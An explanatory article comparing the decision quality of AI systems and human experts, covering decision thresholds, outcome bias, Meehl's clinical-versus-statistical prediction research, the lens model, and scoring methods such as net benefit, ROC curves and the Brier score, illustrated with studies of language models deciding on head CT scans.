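# Comparing the decision quality of AI systems with human judgement

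## What makes one decision better than another?

To compare the decision quality of AI systems with that of people, researchers typically give both the same cases and score their answers. They have done this with medical diagnoses, bail hearings, forecasts of world events and scientific research. Which side scores better often depends on what the researchers count as a good decision.

Decision quality is how good a choice was, given what the person or system could know when making it. It depends on the result they should have expected from the choice, not on luck.

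Suppose an adult arrives at an emergency department after a fall, awake and talking, with a headache. The physician must decide whether to order a CT scan of the head. A scan would reveal bleeding inside the skull, which can kill. But most such patients have no bleeding, and the scan exposes them to radiation and costs money.

### Prediction, judgement and decision

A prediction is an estimate of what is true or what will happen, such as a physician's estimate of the probability that a patient who has fallen has an injury inside the skull. Judgement is the weighing of evidence and values, in this case how far to trust the patient's account of the fall and how much worse a missed bleed is than a needless scan. The decision is the act of ordering the scan or sending the patient home.

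Economists sometimes use "judgement" more narrowly. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses the word only for working out payoffs, meaning the gain or loss from each combination of choice and outcome. In its example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank is certain that the payment is fraudulent, it refuses, and the size of the potential loss hardly matters. If it is unsure, it needs to know how much it would lose by approving a fraudulent payment and how much by refusing an honest customer.

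The standard way to combine the two is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The better act is the one with the higher total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scan is a loss of 1 unit, a missed injury is a loss of 50, and a scan always prevents the larger loss. If the probability of injury is *p*, the average loss is 1 from scanning and 50*p* from sending the patient home. Scanning is the better choice when *p* is above 1/50, or 2%. This is the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which one acts. A physician who thinks a missed injury is 200 times as bad as a scan should scan above 0.5%, so two physicians can agree about a patient's chances and still reasonably disagree about whether to scan.

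A small study from a Greek hospital shows how much a model's predictions can differ from its decisions. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-5 for CT Imaging*, Lampros, Romeo and colleagues (2026) gave the records of 127 adults with mild head injuries to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since overtaken. CT scans had shown an injury in 73 of the patients. The researchers told the model to use the clinical judgement of an emergency physician and asked whether each patient had an injury, and it answered yes for 53. They also asked whether it would recommend a scan, and it answered yes for 115. These answers are consistent, because a scan can be well worth ordering for somebody who is probably unhurt. But the model would look dangerous to a reader who saw only the first set of answers, which missed 39 of the 73 injuries, and indiscriminate to one who saw only the second.

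Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could work out payoffs, because an AI system had no way to discover what people value. That assumption looks dated now that a language model will give a recommendation to anyone who asks, since a recommendation implies some weighing of missed injuries against needless scans. It is harder to say where that weighing comes from. When the Greek team asked GPT-5.1 for its reasons, it cited published rules for head scans, whose writers had already decided that missing an injury was much worse than ordering a needless scan.

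### Why a good decision can end badly

Suppose the threshold is still 2% and 1,000 patients each have a 1% chance of injury. Scanning them all produces a loss of 1,000 units. Sending them all home produces a loss of about 500, because about ten will have an injury and each missed injury counts as 50. On these payoffs, sending them home is the better policy, even though about ten people come to harm. Any one of the ten could fairly say that a scan would have helped, but that doesn't mean the physician chose badly.

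A gamble with less at stake illustrates the same point. A man can choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, so he should take it if every dollar matters equally to him, even though he will get nothing one time in five. (If he needs exactly $200 for tomorrow's rent, the payoffs are different and he should take the certain money.) Luck matters less over a long series of such choices. After one gamble, he has a 20% chance of being worse off than if he had taken the $200. After ten, the chance is about 12%, and after a hundred, it is below one in a thousand. We can therefore learn a good deal about a way of deciding from a long record of results, but very little from a single result.

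People find this hard to keep in mind. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 40 people to rate the quality of the man's thinking in that gamble on a scale from −30 to 30. They explained that a fair roulette wheel settled the result and that he knew nothing more than the raters did. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. In an earlier experiment, 20 students rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of these students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their own ratings had shown the bias.

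Outcomes also affected whom people trusted. In another experiment, students read about a classmate who drew two cards for money, the first from a deck of unknown make-up and the second from an ordinary deck, with red cards winning. Half of the students read that the classmate won both draws, and the other half read that the classmate lost both. The loser had reasoned better, because switching decks makes more sense after a losing card, which suggests that the unknown deck holds few red cards. Yet 13 of the 29 students who read about the winner became more willing to let that person decide for them, compared with 3 of the 29 who read about the loser.

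Baron and Hershey tested only twenty students, but their main result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the decision averaged 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Baron and Hershey's students had endorsed the principle that outcomes should not count, but only 44 participants in the larger study did. Those 44 showed the bias too. The effect may not extend to every kind of evaluation. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports a failed attempt to reproduce it in ratings of how ethical a decision was.

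Outcomes can still be useful evidence of decision quality. Baron and Hershey point out that an evaluator who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a hint of bad reasoning. A hospital that has bought an AI system and cannot see how it reaches its answers is often in this position. But it should look at hundreds of cases rather than a single publicized one.

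### Correspondence and coherence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond sorted the standards for evaluating judgements into two families, correspondence and coherence. Correspondence is the match between a judgement and the fact it is about. Coherence is the consistency of a person's judgements with one another. *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction* (Polonioli, 2015) traces the history of these two families.

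Accuracy and calibration are both correspondence standards. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a judgement matches the right answer. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a well-calibrated physician gives each of a group of patients a 10% chance of having an injury, about one in ten of them should turn out to have one. Checking either standard requires finding out what was true in each case.

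We can check whether someone's probability estimates are coherent, meaning consistent with each other, without knowing whether they are accurate. Suppose a physician thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient takes blood thinners, and puts the chance of bleeding at 5% if the patient takes them and 1% if not. The overall chance of bleeding must then be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. If the same physician says 3% when asked directly, the estimates are inconsistent. When the threshold for a scan is 2%, whether the patient gets one or goes home would then depend on how a colleague phrased the question.

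*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this kind of check to seven current language models, asking for the overall probability and for its parts in separate conversations. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the stated overall probability and the one calculated from the parts differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, even when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since two answers that disagree cannot both be right.

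Two answers that agree can still both be wrong. On the questions where Gemini 3.8 Flash was nearly consistent, its direct answers were still off by the equivalent of about 10 percentage points near even odds. Passing one test of coherence is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five somewhat older models on the rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either alone, and reports violations in 0 to 10% of items. The same models failed 28 to 33% of the time on a check that probabilities move steadily in one direction as some factor grows stronger.

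Some writers extend "coherence" to include the fit between a judgement and an accepted theory. *Coherence and correspondence in medicine* (Tape, 2009) uses the word this way and gives an example of how such a judgement can go wrong. Cardiologists had sound theoretical reasons to restore a normal rhythm in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The AFFIRM trial then randomly assigned 4,060 patients to that treatment or to one that only slowed the heart. Restoring the rhythm brought no clear advantage and led to more hospital stays and adverse drug effects.

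Polonioli thinks this kind of stretching has made both words too vague to be useful, and prefers to ask whether a decision-maker follows the rules of rationality or achieves relevant goals. The complaint seems fair, but the two words still work well for predictions. They don't work for payoffs, because no fact makes a patient's dread of radiation correct or incorrect. A full account of a decision therefore has to specify whose goals the decision should serve.

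### Which system, and better at what?

"AI system" covers several different things. The simplest is a fixed formula, such as the Canadian CT Head Rule, a checklist of warning signs that anyone can apply on paper. A second kind is a statistical model that researchers fit to past cases, so the data, rather than an expert, determine how much each sign counts. Language models such as GPT-5.1 learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions about head injuries without training on a particular hospital's patients. An agent, usually built around a language model, acts over many steps. It might read the patient's history, order a blood test, wait for the result and then book a scan, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong too.

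The Greek study included all of these except agents. A statistical model correctly predicted whether a patient was injured in 74.0% of cases, compared with 69.3% for senior physicians, 66.9% for junior physicians and 54.3% for GPT-5.1 when told to act as an emergency physician. The gap between the statistical model and the senior physicians could be due to chance. When Lampros and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to apply published clinical rules instead, it went from the least sensitive predictor in the study to the most sensitive, catching 67 of the 73 injuries, but it also reported injuries in 42 of the 54 patients who had none.

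Competence is the ability to bring about a given result across a range of situations. It is distinct from the intended goal, which is what the people who build or use a system want it to achieve. That goal may differ from what they score the system on. The Greek team scored predictions against any injury visible on the scan, including any skull fracture. A hospital presumably wants patients to recover with as little needless radiation as possible. A system could be very competent at predicting small fractures that need no treatment, yet do little to help the hospital achieve that goal.

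So the claim that a system is "better than humans" is incomplete without the task, the people, the conditions and the payoffs. In the Greek study, the task was prediction from a spreadsheet. The people were two senior and two junior physicians who never saw the patients, and choosing others could have changed the result. Even a fixed checklist can perform differently under different conditions. According to *Biomarkers and clinical rules for the management of mild traumatic brain injury*, a review from January 2026, the New Orleans Criteria for head scans caught every injury in the original study but 86% in a later test on other patients.

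Changing how much each kind of error matters can reverse the ranking of two decision-makers, even if their answers stay the same. *Large Language Model Decision Support for Cranial CT in Pediatric Head Trauma* (Cesur, Halici and Kurtoglu, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with PECARN, a checklist for deciding which children need a CT scan, on 819 children with head injuries. Of these, 143 went on to surgery, intensive care or another serious outcome. GPT-5.2 would have left 13 of the 143 unscanned and PECARN 11, but GPT-5.2 would have ordered 159 fewer scans. GPT-5.2 comes out ahead if missing such a child is less than about 80 times as bad as a scan. If missing one is worse than that, PECARN beats GPT-5.2, but scanning all 819 would have been better than following either. The comparison included only children whom physicians had already chosen to scan, and left out 647 others who were not scanned.

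## Why do simple formulas so often match or beat experts?

PECARN is only a checklist, yet it came close to matching GPT-5.2. Results like this go back almost a century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each of them, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

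The psychologist Paul Meehl brought together about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. (Meehl had scored one study as a win for the experts, but a later correction turned it into a tie.)

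### Gathering data and combining data

Meehl's argument rested on a distinction between gathering data and combining them into a single prediction. The data can be test scores, police records or a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. Clinical prediction means combining them in one's head or by talking them over in a meeting. Statistical or mechanical prediction means applying a fixed rule, so that the same data always produce the same answer. Both terms describe the method, whatever the profession, so a parole board that discusses a case is predicting clinically, while a physician who adds up a checklist is predicting statistically.

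In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a formula predicted outcomes better than psychiatric staff did, using the same kind of vague material that psychiatrists relied on every day. Wittman built a scale from 30 ratings of each patient and set the weights by hand. Many of the ratings were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale correctly classified 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission and 85% of the 139 who did not improve. The staff, predicting at a conference, got 52% and 49% right, and even these figures were probably inflated because staff also judged how the treatment had turned out.

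### How often do experts win?

The best-known count of how often formulas beat experts comes from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, with predictions ranging from diagnoses to business failures. Each study had to compare experts and formulas on the same people, without giving the formula information that the experts lacked. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

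In one version of the tally, Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win for either side only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. The eight studies that favored experts had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little or no difference. Experts seldom beat formulas, though formulas beat experts in slightly less than half of the studies. A formula is also usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

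Two later meta-analyses reached similar conclusions. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners and found 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the most stringent set of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. The two reviews are not wholly independent evidence, because they draw on much of the same literature.

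*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) examined hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. It measured validity, the correlation between predictions and results, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. For job performance, the average validity was 0.44 when a formula combined the data and 0.28 when people did, even though the people knew the job and often had extra information. For grades, it was 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for people. For other academic results, such as completing a degree, formulas and people were almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.46. Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five kinds of result, but it never reversed.

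Formulas have a weaker record in medical diagnosis. In the few direct comparisons, published rules for diagnosing a particular condition have rarely outperformed physicians. The two often differ mainly in their balance between false alarms and missed cases.

### Noise, and models of the judge

One reason people do badly is noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. When 208 criminal judges read the same 16 invented cases, they unanimously recommended prison in only three. In one case the average recommended term was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years. Individuals also change their own ratings of the same case from one week to the next, which a formula doesn't do.

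A formula that imitates an expert can make better judgements than the expert, which shows how much consistency matters. To build one, a researcher uses the expert's past judgements to estimate how much weight the expert gave each fact, then applies those weights the same way to every case. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, and economists later built a "predicted judge" for bail decisions in much the same way. In a 1970 study, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell neurosis from psychosis using personality test scores. Formulas containing only the psychologists' own policies predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologists they imitated in 26 of the 29 cases.

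Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether the experts' weights were any good. He and his colleague Corrigan had built thousands of formulas with random weights, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. They also tried putting all the facts on a common scale and weighting them equally. The table shows the average validity of each method.

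| What people predicted | The judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

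Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, or better. This suggests that a formula that copies the experts mostly preserves their knowledge of which facts matter and in which direction. Equal weights did better still. Weights fitted to the data did best of all when there were 861 patients to learn from, but equal weights beat them when there were only 90 students and ten facts about each. Dawes suggests that fitting weights is worthwhile only with about 15 or 20 cases for each fact.

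Exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank people similarly. For example, if two test scores *X* and *Y* are unrelated, a formula that counts *X* twice and *Y* once still has a correlation of 0.8 with one that counts *X* once and *Y* twice. When the scores tend to rise and fall together, as school grades and aptitude tests do, the correlation is even higher.

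Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, for example, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal. The doctors rated several features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the individual features did predict survival.

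### The lens model

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates these sources of error. Suppose a manager rates job applicants using a test score, an interview score and references. We fit one formula that predicts the applicants' later performance from these cues, and another that predicts the manager's ratings from the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the resulting equation for the manager's validity, *r*:

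*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

- *G*, matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the manager weights the cues much as the world does.
- *R*ₑ, predictability, is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and actual performance. It limits what anyone can achieve by adding up these cues.
- *R*ₛ, consistency, is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the manager's actual ratings.
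- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the manager knows something useful that the formulas do not capture.

If *C* is zero, matching is 0.9, predictability is 0.6 and consistency is 0.7, the manager's validity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. A model of the manager is perfectly consistent, so consistency rises to 1 and validity to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Using the best possible weights would also raise matching to 1, and validity would reach 0.60. In this example, inconsistency lowers the manager's validity by 0.16 and imperfect weights lower it by 0.06.

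With these numbers, the manager's private knowledge would make up the difference only if *C* were at least about 0.28. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgement tasks and found an average *C* of 0.05. For tasks with expert judges it was 0.17, which would raise the manager's validity only to about 0.48. Across all the tasks, the judges' average validity was 0.55, and the estimate for models of the same judges was 0.64.

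These averages are rough. The estimate for the models assumes they would do as well on new cases, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes earlier reviews for failing to correct for measurement error and similar problems. Low "consistency" may also reflect a sensible rule that a weighted sum cannot express, rather than noise, as when a manager cares about references only if the test score is poor.

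### The broken leg and other objections

Meehl himself raised the most famous objection. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. We then learn that the professor has a broken leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the formula. Each such fact is too rare for a formula to include, but there are many of them, and together they might affect a good number of cases.

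Grove and Meehl reply that experts must be wrong at least as often as they are right when they depart from the formula. Experts and the formula score the same on the cases where they agree, so if experts were usually right on the rest, they would score higher overall, and in the studies they don't. A hip cast is an unusually good reason to depart from the formula because both the fact and its effect are certain. A parole board that feels a prisoner has changed can't be certain of either the change or its effect.

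This reply is a good argument against overriding formulas freely, but Grove and Meehl acknowledge that it doesn't show every override is a mistake. If an expert and a formula disagree on 20 yes-or-no cases, five might be real broken legs, with the expert right about all of them. The other 15 might come from the expert's inconsistent weighting, with the expert right about only three. The formula would then get 12 cases right and the expert eight, but someone who overrode the formula only for the broken legs would get 17 right. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts should set a high bar for overriding a formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether this works.

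People may underrate formulas because their blunders are easy to see. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had been found to do better.

In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula had and more, which counts against the objection that researchers gave them poor information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors interviewed each new student and saw personality tests, interest tests and an eight-page personal record. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better. Grove and colleagues also found that clinical predictions did worse relative to formulas when the data included an interview.

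The objection still has some merit, because experts who are handed a sheet of numbers don't get to do the part of the job that people do well. In tasks with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average validity of 0.62 when judges had to work out the cues for themselves and 0.46 when the researchers supplied them. The advantage of replacing judges with models was also smaller when judges found their own cues. The physicians in the Greek head-injury study worked from a spreadsheet, so they were in the less favourable condition.

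Critics also say that researchers chose tasks that suit formulas. Dawes answered that in 25 years the critics had failed to produce a task on which experts did better using the same codable data. But the critics are partly right, because a study of this kind needs facts that someone can code and a result that someone can measure. Weighted sums also work best when raising any one measure always moves the expected result in the same direction. The evidence is strong for parole, grades and job performance, but much weaker for problems where the hard part is working out what to look for.

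### What carries over to language models

A language model combines data more like a committee than a checklist, even though it is a computer program. It produces an answer from the facts without giving each one a fixed, visible weight. In the Greek study, GPT-5.1 did worse than a statistical model that used the same records, as many experts had in earlier comparisons with statistical models.

Irrelevant details can also shift a language model's answers. In a test reported in *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose the better of two stories. It picked the first story 78% of the time when that story was labelled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. Setting a model to answer identical prompts identically would not fix this, because the weight it gives each detail would still change with the wording.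 Larger models may be less prone to such shortcuts. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), the smallest models' choices between two items followed surface cues more closely than the figures the models themselves gave, while larger models relied more on the figures.

Language models, like Einhorn's doctors, can misuse information they have. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight language models and their further-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. A simple classifier using the models' internal states could separate the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers could not, and often ranked them backwards. Unlike Einhorn's doctors, a model can be retrained. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, further training corrected the answers of several models that had started out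 badly.

The broken-leg objection has more force for language models than it had for formulas, since a model that reads a patient's whole record can detect a hip cast that no checklist mentions. But Grove and Meehl's arithmetic still applies, so before letting a language model overrule a formula, a hospital should count how often the model was right when the two disagreed. The objection about poor information applies unchanged, because a model given only a spreadsheet can't use the written record.

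Language models somewhat weaken the complaint about tasks that suit formulas, because they can turn free text into the coded facts that formulas need. A hospital could have a model read the notes and rate each warning sign, then use a formula to add up the ratings. This would follow Dawes's division of labour, with the model in the expert's place, but it would work only if the model's ratings were reliable.

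## How is decision quality scored?

Most of the studies described so far scored judgements by accuracy or by their correlation with later results. Neither measure accounts for how bad each mistake is.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have, and sends anyone who seems likely enough to have it for a further test. The penalties, invented for this example, are 10 points for missing a sick person and 1 point for a false alarm, which means sending a healthy person for the further test. A physician and an AI system each decide all 1,000 cases. The AI system estimates each person's probability of disease and sends everyone above 50% for the further test.

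### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the decision-maker flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it doesn't flag. The physician has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, which means 10 misses and 180 false alarms. The AI has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%, which means 40 misses and 27 false alarms. The AI is right 93.3% of the time and the physician 81%. But if a miss counts as 10 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the physician's mistakes add up to 10 × 10 + 180 = 280 units and the AI's to 40 × 10 + 27 = 427.

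Accuracy is especially misleading when the condition is rare. Someone who flagged nobody would be 90% accurate, more than the physician, but would incur a loss of 1,000 units. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking decision-makers by accuracy amounts to treating both kinds of error as equally bad. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, where more than half of the relevant papers used it.

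### The decision threshold

The AI's decisions cost so much because 50% is the wrong threshold for these payoffs. If a person has the disease with probability *p*, leaving them alone costs 10*p* on average and flagging them costs 1 − *p*. Flagging is cheaper when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. In general:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Each cost in the formula is how much worse the error is than the right choice for the same person. In the head-scan example, a miss cost 50 units and a scan cost 1 unit even for a patient with an injury, so a miss was 49 units worse than a correct scan. The formula gives 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, the same threshold as before.

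Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general formula and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, a dataset of German loan applicants came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost.

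Suppose the AI gives 87 people a 69% probability of disease, 113 people 28%, and the other 800 people 1%. These probabilities are well calibrated, so 60 of the 87, 32 of the 113 and 8 of the 800 are sick. A 50% threshold flags only the 87. A 9.1% threshold flags the 113 as well, which raises sensitivity to 92% and lowers specificity to 88%. With each missed case counted as 10 false alarms, the total loss falls to 8 × 10 + 108 = 188.

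| Who decides | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 10 | 180 | 81.0% | 280 |
| AI with a 50% threshold | 40 | 27 | 93.3% | 427 |
| AI with a 9.1% threshold | 8 | 108 | 88.4% | 188 |
| Flag nobody | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 1,000 |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 900 | 10.0% | 900 |

The AI makes the same predictions at both thresholds, but its decisions are worse than the physician's at one and better at the other. Researchers should therefore separately compare how well the AI and the physician tell sick people from healthy ones and how well their thresholds suit the payoffs. A bad threshold is also much easier to fix than bad predictions, at least in software.

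Which decision-maker does better can also depend on the payoffs. At the 50% threshold, the AI has 30 more misses and 153 fewer false alarms than the physician, so the physician does better only if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. At the 9.1% threshold, the AI makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it does better however the two are weighted.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found differences in medical advice that accuracy alone would not have shown. Most of the language models tested, including the older GPT-4o, were about as accurate as clinicians on the basic cases, but several models recommended self-care much less often than the clinicians.

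### Net benefit

Medical researchers often express the same trade-off as net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the measure, which in terms of counts is:

net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

*TP* is the number of sick people flagged, *FP* the number of false alarms, *n* the number of people and *t* the threshold that suits the payoffs. When *t* is 1/11, the last factor is 1/10, so ten false alarms cancel out one detected case. Compared with flagging nobody, each detected case reduces the total loss by 10 units and each false alarm increases it by 1. The formula divides the net reduction by 10 × 1,000 to express it in detected cases per person screened.

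The physician's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.018 = 0.072, which is equivalent to finding 72 sick people per 1,000 with no false alarms. The AI's is 0.057 with the 50% threshold and 0.081 with the 9.1% threshold. Flagging everybody gives 0.010 and flagging nobody gives 0. A system isn't worth using unless its net benefit is higher than both of these, even if its accuracy is high.

Because patients and doctors have different values, Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. In their invented study of prostate biopsies, a doctor who recommends a biopsy when the risk of aggressive cancer is above 10% treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A prediction model gave the highest net benefit at most thresholds up to 20%, but giving everyone a biopsy was better at thresholds below 2% or 3%.

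### Ranking and the ROC curve

The ROC curve shows how well a system ranks cases by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The AI's curve passes through 60% sensitivity at a 3% false alarm rate and 92% at 12%. The physician's result, 90% sensitivity at a 20% false alarm rate, lies below this curve.

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC is 0.92. A physician who only answers yes or no has a single point rather than a curve, so the fair comparison is between that point and the AI's curve. Averaging the points of several physicians can make them look worse at ranking than they are. If they rank patients equally well but use different thresholds,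 the average point usually falls below the curve they share.

The same plot helps explain why GPT-5.1, in the Greek head-injury study, caught more injuries but also raised more false alarms when told to apply published rules. The rules mostly changed its threshold. With either instruction, its sensitivity was less than 15 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate, and random guessing would make the two equal.

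### Calibration and the Brier score

AUC doesn't measure calibration. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten. The ranking stays the same, so the AUC does too, but a man whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4% and decline a biopsy. In the screening example, the AI's highest probability would fall from 69% to 6.9%, so it would flag nobody at a threshold of 9.1%.

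To check calibration, researchers group cases by stated probability and count how often the event happened in each group. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, did this for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. But good calibration isn't enough either. A 10% probability for each of the 1,000 people in the screening example would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the clinic decide whom to test.

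Brier proposed a score that depends on both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The usual modern version is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Brier's own version counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles the score for yes-or-no events. In an example where it rained on three of ten occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

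Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by stating something other than what they believed. A scoring rule is proper if honest probabilities give the best expected score, and strictly proper if anything else gives a worse one, in the terms of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Suppose a physician believes that a patient has a 10% chance of disease but states a probability *f*. The expected Brier score is:

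0.1 × (1 − *f*)² + 0.9 × *f*² = 0.09 + (*f* − 0.1)²

The expected penalty is lowest when *f* is 0.1, so the physician does best by being honest. If the penalty were the distance between *f* and the outcome, without squaring, the honest answer would have an expected penalty of 0.18, while an answer of 0% would have one of only 0.10. The physician would then do best by saying the patient is certainly healthy.

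For cases grouped by their stated probability, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. For the AI it is practically zero.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall rate of 10%. It is 0.0405 for the AI, and it would be zero for someone who gave everybody the same probability.
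- Uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It depends only on how common the disease is, so Brier scores from populations with different disease rates are not directly comparable.

The AI's Brier score is therefore 0.0495. Dividing its probabilities by ten leaves resolution unchanged but raises the calibration error to 0.0409. This raises the Brier score to 0.0904, which is slightly worse than giving everyone a 10% probability.

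The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a sick person had a predicted risk of 1%, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6, and at 0.1% it is 6.9. The Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. A prediction of 0% for something that then happens gives an infinite logarithmic penalty, so one such case makes the average penalty infinite, however good the other predictions are.

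Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score is equivalent to the average loss from a system's decisions across all thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) had objected that the Brier score's average includes thresholds no clinician would use.

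Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over plausible thresholds, and this can change which model scores best. They tested this on breast cancer predictions, where recommended thresholds for a preventive drug range from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had a worse ordinary Brier score than the other three models (0.0415 against 0.0263), but it did best within the recommended range. The ordinary score still makes sense when nobody knows what decisions the forecasts will be used for.

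### Rubrics and blinded raters

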